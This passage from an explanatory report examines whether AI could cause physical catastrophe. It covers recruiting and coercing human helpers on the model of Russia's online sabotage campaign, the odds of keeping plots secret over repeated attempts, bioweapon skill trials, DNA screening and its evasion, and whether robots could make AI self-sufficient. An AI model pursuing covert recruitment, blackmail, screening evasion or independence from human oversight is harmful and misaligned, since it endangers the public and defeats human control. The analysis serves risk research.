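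Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. The attacker wanted money, which a victim can send in minutes. Forcing someone to work is harder, because a person under threat has to be watched, may do the job badly, and knows from the first message that a hostile party exists. An AI would also need a secret to expose or some other means of doing harm, so it would have to be good at hacking or research before it could threaten anyone effectively.

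### Saboteurs recruited online

The closest human parallel is Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of its diplomats, many of whom they accused of spying. Russian services came to rely more on local people recruited through messaging apps, mainly Telegram. A recruit knew the handler as a name on a screen who sent instructions and money, much as an AI would. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024, though not all of them involved online recruits.

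The pay was often low. In Poland, recruits started by putting up posters for a few dollars each and moved on to hiding cameras beside railway lines for a few hundred. A Polish court convicted 14 members of the network in December 2023. Recruits were offered more for arson. A Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024 and was sentenced to more than three years in prison. Lithuanian prosecutors said the teenager had been promised €10,000 and a used BMW.

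One recruit can also find the others. Dylan Earl, a young British man, contacted people from Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, on Telegram and organised an arson attack in March 2024 on an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. The fire did about £1 million of damage. Earl recruited accomplices himself, so his handlers didn't have to. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years and jailed five other people.

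More ambitious operations went wrong partly through luck. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire in Germany, Britain and Poland, and another failed to ignite. German officials said the parcel in Leipzig would have burned in mid-air if its flight had not been late. Lithuanian prosecutors said in 2025 that 15 people were suspects in the plot.

The campaign has been heaviest inside Ukraine, whose security service said in 2025 that it had arrested more than 700 people for sabotage and similar crimes since the spring of 2024, about a quarter of them under 18. Some of the recruits did not know what they were carrying. In March 2025 a bomb killed a 17-year-old in Ivano-Frankivsk and badly injured a 15-year-old, and the security service said the teenagers' Russian handlers had set it off remotely.

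The parallel suggests that anonymous strangers can buy arson and spying for modest sums, and that the organiser loses little when recruits are caught. Earl is in prison while his handlers are not, and an AI would have the same advantage. Recruits also seem suited to carrying, filming and burning things but not to skilled work, since those who posted the parcels did not have to design the devices. Russia probably gets better results than an AI working alone could expect, because it has a budget, trained officers and years of practice.

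### The arithmetic of secrecy

Each additional intermediary is another person who might go to the police, boast to a friend or get caught by chance. As in the earlier example of a ruler's plot, assume that each person independently has the same chance of exposing the plan:

| Chance that each person exposes the plan | Plan with 10 people stays secret | Plan with 50 people stays secret |
|---|---|---|
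| 1% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.005 |

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how likely people working for an AI are to expose a plan. The chance is presumably lower for someone who thinks he is photographing a building for an estate agent than for someone who knows he is part of an attack. This favours dividing the work among unwitting people, but that takes more people. If each unwitting person has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan, 50 of them would keep it secret about as often as 10 knowing participants with a 5 per cent chance each.

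An AI could also try again. If a plan involves 50 people who each have a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.08. If the AI makes 30 independent attempts, the chance that at least one stays secret is 0.91. This is the strongest argument against relying on exposure for protection, and it is why a determined attacker who can withstand failures is so dangerous. But 30 attempts would take 1,500 people, and on average about 28 of the 30 would be exposed.

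Defenders would learn from 28 exposed plots. After the first few, police would know what the job offers looked like, sites such as RentAHuman would block them, and people who received one would be more suspicious. Suppose each helper's chance of giving the plan away starts at 5 per cent and rises by one percentage point after each exposure. The chance that at least one of the 30 attempts stays secret is then about 0.17, compared with 0.91 if defenders learn nothing, and nearly all of that 0.17 comes from the first five attempts. So the outcome depends much more on how quickly defenders learn than on how many times the AI can try. Their learning depends on people recognising that the exposed plots had the same author, which is difficult if each arrested helper knows only a screen name.

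Exposure also prevents harm only if it comes in time. Police caught Earl after the warehouse had burned, and most of the arrests in the Russian campaign also came after the damage. A plan that must stay secret for one evening is much less likely to be exposed in time than one that must stay secret for years. If each of 10 people has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a plan every year, the chance that it stays secret for five years is about 8 per cent, the same as for a one-year plan involving 50 people. An AI that wanted a hidden base with human caretakers would face odds like these, but an AI or a criminal planning a fire would need secrecy only until the fire was set.

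## Laboratories and the making of weapons

The people Russian handlers recruited online carried, filmed and burned things, but making a biological weapon takes someone who can spend months in a laboratory working with living material that often dies, changes or becomes contaminated. The sceptics think intelligence can't replace such a person, while others expect AI to teach someone the work, hire someone who can do it, or automate it. Researchers have tested part of this disagreement by having beginners do laboratory work, some with AI and some without.

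A written method always leaves out something a person needs to carry it out. Someone baking bread from a recipe for the first time doesn't know how the dough should feel, and the first loaves are usually poor. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and don't fully write down. Laboratory work depends on it, as well as on materials, working equipment, and enough time and money to fail repeatedly.

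### What past weapons programmes achieved

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the former American and Soviet programmes and argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that gathering the information and expertise for a biological weapon does not guarantee success. Her 2014 book of the same title gives the costs and results of several programmes.

| Programme | Time and money | Result |
|---|---|---|
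| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Bombs filled with several known agents. Work on engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | A small arsenal with half a dozen agents |
| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Only poisons for assassinations |
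| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had trained scientists as well as money. It did better with chemistry than with biology, and in 1995 it killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the sect might have killed hundreds or even thousands if it had released the poison as it originally planned. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, told the newsletter that researchers understand the operational side of an attack, such as releasing the poison, less well than the laboratory work. Language models are already good at some kinds of planning, so they might help an attacker more with operations than in the laboratory.

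Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge is a case involving professionals, described in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make the weapon from these alone, and took five years to achieve production. They closed the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the original designers came to work beside them, and adapting the method to local equipment and conditions took three additional years of testing. An AI's advice is also a set of written instructions, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a beginner can't tell when it is wrong.

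She also argues that no single person holds all the knowledge a programme needs. Some of it exists only in a team that has worked together, and disappears when the team breaks up. Such a team is especially hard to build in a secret programme.

This history is a limited guide to the present because most of these programmes served armies, which wanted large quantities and reliable bombs, and all of them took place before much of today's laboratory equipment existed. It shows that money and instructions were not enough, but it does not show how much of the missing skill a small group would still need today.

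### How long does practical skill take to learn?

SecureBio's scientists think people concerned with biosecurity rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argue that the term covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty, and they estimate how long each takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
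| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order, and spotting common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. But the Soviet plant Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes was held up by the need to adapt a procedure, and her critics also expect such adaptation to take months or years. The two sides therefore disagree about which skills the easiest route requires, and neither can settle the question publicly without revealing details that would help an attacker.

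Biological attacks are surprisingly rare if basic skills are so common. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. Most people with the skill don't want to kill anyone. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who already had the skill and the equipment. Amodei worries that AI will give the skill to the larger number of people who have only the motive.

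### A trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI does this. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

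The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Staff trained them in safety and in the general use of AI, but gave them only the goals of the tasks. The participants had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones.

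The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is no evidence that AI helped, and only very weak evidence that it didn't, because just nine people completed the tasks.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They later calculated that, because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

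*Uplift* means how much better people do with AI than with the tools they already had. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate of uplift. They estimated that AI made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 per cent.

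The trial therefore neither shows nor rules out a meaningful effect, but it makes a tenfold effect very unlikely for these people, with these models and this amount of time. The AI group got further through the steps of most tasks, and 69 per cent of its members learned to keep cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show what a technique looks like.

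The trial by Hong and colleagues was easier than a real attack because it left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the steps separately rather than as one complete project. It was harder in another respect, because the sessions totalled only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and participants were not allowed to study the subject between sessions, whereas a determined person could continue for a year.

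The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters considered a future trial that found a larger effect, a fivefold uplift. They thought such a result would go with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles, such as a lack of motive or materials, to limit how much the extra skill would raise the risk.

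### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

AI models do much better on written tests of the same subject. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Götting, whose team at SecureBio created the test, told Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit only because they, unlike a language model, can't hold so many facts in their heads without years of experience.

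AI can also make beginners much better at biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best advice.

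*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, attributes much of the gap between these results and the trial to bad advice from AI rather than to participants' lack of manual skill. The analysis used participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks for the task of assembling DNA, which begins with a choice that needs only a computer.

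The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who asked for materials as having made the right choice. Only 12 of the 56 finished the task, which suggested a success rate at the bench of 21 per cent. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the rate was 41 per cent.

If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. The choice is also part of only one of the three core tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes they found, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

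Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the closest exercise, held in November, in which novices had five hours to write a plan for rebuilding a known virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, another 2026 model. Expert graders gave the Beam group lower scores. The exercise involved no laboratory work and had no internet-only group, so it doesn't measure how much either model helps.

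*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that AI may help people with basic university training in biology more than it helps beginners, because trained people ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about untrained ones, as the two-input formula would suggest.

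### What the developers have concluded

AI companies decide for themselves how dangerous their models' knowledge of biology is. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a 2024 laboratory experiment by Anthropic found no proof that its model Claude helped people perform basic procedures better. Later, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those with only the internet. In 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections to that model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who had a basic scientific education.

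Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In 2026 Anthropic went further, finding that its models had reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of weapon. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached this threshold, although without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

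These judgements don't contradict the trial, because they concern newer models and rely largely on written tests and planning exercises, and because a cautious company will act before it has proof. They are also the companies' own assessments of products they sell. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates to the real world.

Some people with laboratories have already asked AI for help. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had interrupted several such attempts that year by scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons. Some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories abroad, according to Enikos' summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the newspaper that today's chatbots add relatively little to the risk. He is more concerned about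 models that are trained directly on genetic data.

Models of that kind can now design simple viruses that work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 genomes designed by AI became viruses that infect and kill bacteria but are harmless to people. The researchers had to build and test roughly 300 designs to find these 16, so about 95 per cent failed, even though the virus is very small. This weakens the sceptics' claim that nobody can design something new from existing records, but supports their claim that designers need experiments to find out what works.

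### Laboratories that run by remote control

A *cloud laboratory* uses mostly robots to carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. If AI can use one, neither a malicious person nor the AI needs manual laboratory skills. Noah Smith's worst fear, a terrorist who takes over automated virology laboratories, depends on this.

AI has already directed laboratory experiments. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. It looked up how to carry out two well-known chemical reactions, wrote the code for the machines and corrected its own errors. People carried the sample plates between machines but made none of the decisions. In February 2026 OpenAI and a biotechnology company reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over several rounds, learning from each, and had cut the cost of making a protein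 by 40 per cent. Robots ran the reactions, while people handled the chemicals and improved the procedures.

In both cases AI took over the planning and much of the routine work, while people still stocked the machines, moved things between them and dealt with problems. Both projects used short, repeatable procedures that suit machines. Transformer's article, published the same month as the GPT-5 result, says that many tasks in biological engineering still have too many steps to automate fully. OpenAI has begun testing its models on longer work, though only in simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which GPT-6.2 had to modify three harmless organisms and plan the checks on its own results.

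Remote laboratories still need skilled people, but the customer no longer has to learn the techniques. The laboratory's engineers have already built them into the machines, and its technicians keep the machines running. Much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument therefore doesn't apply to the procedures a laboratory offers, because its staff have already adapted them to local conditions. But the customer now depends on an organisation that can see the order, ask questions and refuse. These checks replace the difficulty of the work as the obstacle, and they last only as long as people enforce them.

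It is hard for outsiders to judge how well they enforce it, because each operator largely sets its own rules for checking customers. The new American policy on synthetic DNA covers purchases of DNA and of machines that make it, but not of remote laboratory time. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed restricting American investment in foreign laboratory automation and cloud laboratories (National Law Review, *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*). The proposed restrictions are meant to slow rival countries, not to identify dangerous customers.

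The safety systems built into laboratory machines don't help prevent weapons work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that equipment safety and biosecurity need separate controls. A device that stops a robot arm from hitting a technician does not detect that an experiment is part of a weapons project.

No AI agent is known to have started a weapons project, obtained biological materials or run unsupervised experiments to make something dangerous, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

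### Screening orders for DNA

Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires the DNA, which most laboratories buy from companies that make it to order. In 2017 scientists used about $100,000 worth of made-to-order DNA to rebuild a virus that is harmless to people, according to Transformer. *Synthesis screening* means checking each order against sequences from dangerous organisms, and checking that the customer has a good reason to want them.

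For years American companies screened DNA orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties. Staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explain it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders above a minimum length with software that a government agency has tested, and report suspicious orders. The policy also requires new *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory, to refuse jobs that a screening system has not approved. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

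The largest gap is that the policy applies only to people who take federal money. A private company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing, and suppliers that skip the checks have lower costs. 王 (2026) reports other criticisms in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says the minimum length lets someone split an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules apply only in the United States, that older synthesisers remain in use, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering their DNA at all. Endy doubts the agency responsible will have the money to do its part.

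Screening software that looks for a resemblance to known dangerous sequences could also miss a new one that does the same harm. An earlier American standard was due to change in October 2026 from checking resemblance to checking function, but Ram (2026) wrote that month in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance. AI could make this problem worse by designing unfamiliar sequences. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 and earlier models could design DNA that got past screening or DNA that worked, but none could reliably design DNA that did both.

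*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If these targets are independent, about 72 per cent of companies would meet both. An attacker who tried one company after another would probably find one that didn't, but would also be likely to trigger a report to the police before then. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which companies are careless, because an attacker who knew could go straight to them.

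Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers would follow the American screening rules to sell to American customers, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on their own rules.

Screening, like a bank's identity check, is a bigger obstacle for an AI acting alone than for most people who use AI. Suppliers have good reason to trust a university's scientists, for example, because the university vouches for them.

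### Nuclear weapons and scarce material

The main limit on making nuclear weapons has long been fissile material. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. In less than three years they produced a design that experts considered credible. More than half a century later, only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

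An attacker needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear weapon, and making either takes large industrial plants. The United States spent about 90% of the money for its first atomic bombs on producing these materials. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track them in most countries, down to a few kilograms. Biological weapons don't depend on a material that is this hard to make and track, because a small sample of a living organism can be grown into a large one.

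In the two-input formula, σ is therefore close to zero for a nuclear weapon. A better design saves some material, but intelligence can't replace the rest. An AI could help a government build its plants faster or hide them better, but it can't help a lone criminal who has no uranium, except perhaps by helping them steal some. The shortage only delays a state that is willing to pay. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, tested its first bomb in 2006.

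## Robots, and AI that needs no people

Anyone with enough money can buy a robot, which isn't true of enriched uranium, but robots that can do people's work are scarce. This scarcity matters most for human extinction, because one of RAND's four requirements for extinction was that the AI could keep working without human maintainers.

*Self-sufficient AI* is AI that could maintain and expand its own hardware and power supply with no human labour. The term comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR. In her example, if a plague killed everyone, self-sufficient AI systems would keep the power on, repair whatever broke, dig up quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considered such AI plausible within five to ten years.

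Later that year, Cotra and Lee debated in the magazine *Asterisk* when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Part of Cotra's forecast depends on an approach that needs few robots, in which a superintelligent AI invents tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps built partly from living material. The objections to Yudkowsky's tiny factory also apply to this approach, and Lee thinks it might take decades. Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots.

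### Minds or hands?

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because the AI that controls them is poor, as it once was in self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies, especially the hands, are also inadequate.

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, explains the problem with robot hands in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He describes a woman who took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel with the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip.

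AI learned to recognise speech and images from huge collections of recordings. Brooks argues that this worked because engineers had already found ways to capture and transmit the parts of a sound or picture that people need to understand it. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Yet the robot makers Tesla and Figure have said they train their humanoids mainly on video of people using their hands. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells warehouse robots on wheels.

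One reader objected that language models had mastered language without the senses that critics thought they would need, and another that robots could use sensors that people don't have. Brooks replied to the second that he was ruling out only learning from ordinary video, which is a narrower claim than the one in his title. In 2026 a spin-off of the Chinese company AgiBot announced a hand with touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. If the hand works as advertised, it removes one obstacle, but somebody still has to collect the recordings and train robots on them.

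In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sees robot hands as much less of an obstacle. He notes that people have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have since used similar machines for underwater construction and surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, the machine's hardware is good enough for that work and needs only an AI able to control it.

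But these machines do particular jobs for trained operators. Brooks quotes a colleague's estimate that people controlling today's humanoids remotely can do little more than open and close the hands, with a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres. This is enough to fold towels but not to light a match. Better AI could not make such a robot more precise than its body allows, though it could choose jobs and tools that suit it. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on robot arms, and Lee says that people could fit bigger knobs to the world's machines. Poor hands therefore seem more likely to delay robots than to keep them out of most work permanently.

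Brooks also worries that humanoid robots fall over. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by eight, and the energy it needs to stay upright by at least as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. This danger limits how many robots companies can put to work among people, but it would not limit an AI that had no people left to protect.

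### How many robots there are

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000, by the research firm Omdia (Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), to about 18,000, by IDC (CGTN (2026)). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure in between. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

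Few of these robots are used in manufacturing. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts over 60 per cent of the 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year in entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 19 per cent received visitors or served customers, while 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total for those last two uses. In the third quarter most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

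A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, says that over 70 per cent of shipments in the first half went to "industrial and commercial" uses (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026)). The two firms may classify robots differently, since a robot that a company rents out to dance at events is arguably in commercial use.

Lee expects that once somebody has built a good enough robot, it will take ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap and reliable ones. A rough calculation shows what the lower number would take. Counterpoint's third-quarter figure is equivalent to 64,000 robots a year, and its counts for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000. If production doubles every T years, the number of robots built after t more years is:

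54,000 + 64,000 × (T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

When T is one year, the total reaches 100 million after about ten years. The table gives the result for four rates of growth.

| Production doubles every | Basis for the rate | Robots made in 2030 | Total reaches 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids from 2022 to 2025 | 12.5 million | 2032 |
| 9 months | Epoch AI's assumption for the end of 2027 | 2.1 million | 2034 |
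| 12 months | Approximately IDC's forecast growth rate to 2030 | 0.9 million | 2036 |
| 3 years | Average for all types of robot | 0.15 million | 2052 |

The historical rates and the nine-month assumption come from Denain and Rivière's report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted robots for research or publicity. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95 per cent a year and shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030. The table's figure for that growth rate is higher because production in 2026 has exceeded IDC's forecast.

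Denain and Rivière also looked for what would run out first if demand surged. Most parts are plentiful, but a humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision *reducers*, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire present output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. The six-month row of the table goes beyond that, but the nine-month row does not. They assume that people run the expansion, and leave out any help from robots in building more robots.

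Manufacturing alone therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's ten years. But manufacturers would need buyers for all these machines, and a theme park needs only a limited number.

### Breakdowns

The table counts every robot built, including those that no longer work. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, so it has to go back to the factory. If production doubles every year and robots last five years, 97 per cent of those ever built are still working. If they last one year, half are. If they last a week, 1.3 per cent are, so only 1.3 million of 100 million robots built would be in use. It would take about six more years of doubling to have 100 million working at once.

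Repair costs also affect whether anyone buys the robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. A week of that work is worth about $5,000, so a robot that needed a $5,000 repair every week would never pay for itself.

Lee learned to take such problems seriously from sidewalk delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's robots, which carry lunches at walking pace, seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human supervision and thin profits held them back. He thinks robots might never fully replace people, because living hands heal themselves. Engineers have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in many ways, but none that can match a bird's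 energy efficiency and land on a branch.

Lee acknowledges that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could tolerate constant breakdowns, because it could keep repairing and replacing them. Reliability becomes decisive when the work needs millions of robots.

### An industrial explosion

Growth could be much faster if robots built the factories that make robots. In their 2025 essay on this *industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories double about once a year using today's physical technology. In the third, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, an estimate based partly on how fast living things reproduce.

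Binder calculates a similar doubling time of about a year from government statistics. *Input-output tables* record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore goes into a tonne of aluminium. He used the 2017 American tables, which cover 402 industries, to work out how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and most of the output went into building more machines. To illustrate with invented numbers, if $1.4 billion worth of robots, factories and power plants produced $1 billion worth of the same things in a year, and everything they made was put to use immediately, the stock would double in about a year.

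Binder finds that an automated economy would still double in well under two years after allowing for construction time, and would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Growth would also be slow in the early years, because the robots and automated factories would not exist yet. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

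All this assumes that AI can already do any job a person can do remotely, and that such an AI could also operate robots. Binder says current systems are not close to this. His calculation shows how fast growth could be once the problems Brooks and Lee describe are solved, but it is poor evidence about when that will happen.

It does bear on repairs, though. Robots and chips would make up such a small part of the automated economy that it would barely slow down even if they cost ten times as much, or if robots wore out ten times faster than expected. But robots that lasted a week instead of five years would cost about 260 times as much to keep in use, so Lee's objection still matters if the hardware is as fragile as he fears.

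Binder also considers what happens if machines can't do one task in 20. People freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This depends on people being alive and willing to do the work. If everyone were dead and the remaining task was essential, production would stop. So an industrial explosion can begin long before AI could survive without people.

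### Chip factories and people with earpieces

Making advanced chips may include many such tasks. Lee thinks that if all the industry's employees disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong with other settings. The Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan had its staff and still took five years to start production.

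Cotra expects AI companies to train systems on this tacit knowledge before any disaster, because chip supply already limits them and automating the work would be profitable. She also expects later systems to learn unfamiliar work quickly, by reading textbooks and then practising. Lee doubts that automation would speed the factories up much. He supposes that machines already do most of the routine work and people are there to repair them when something unusual happens.

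Both accounts could be right about different parts of the supply chain. Companies have a strong reason to learn what a Taiwanese engineer knows, but less reason to automate a small supplier of a chemical or valve that the engineer's machine depends on. An AI that had to do without people would need all such suppliers automated, and Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will do that work.

People could also stand in for robots. Cotra describes people doing physical work with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI gives them expert instructions. Lee agrees that this could happen a decade or more before robots could replace people affordably. This arrangement resembles Forethought's first stage. Andon Labs' shop and café are small, clumsy examples of it, although their staff also corrected the AI's mistakes.

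Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the robots would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks they would need many more, perhaps tens of millions, because the awkward jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be there, and others have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors elsewhere. Neither has measured this. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people.

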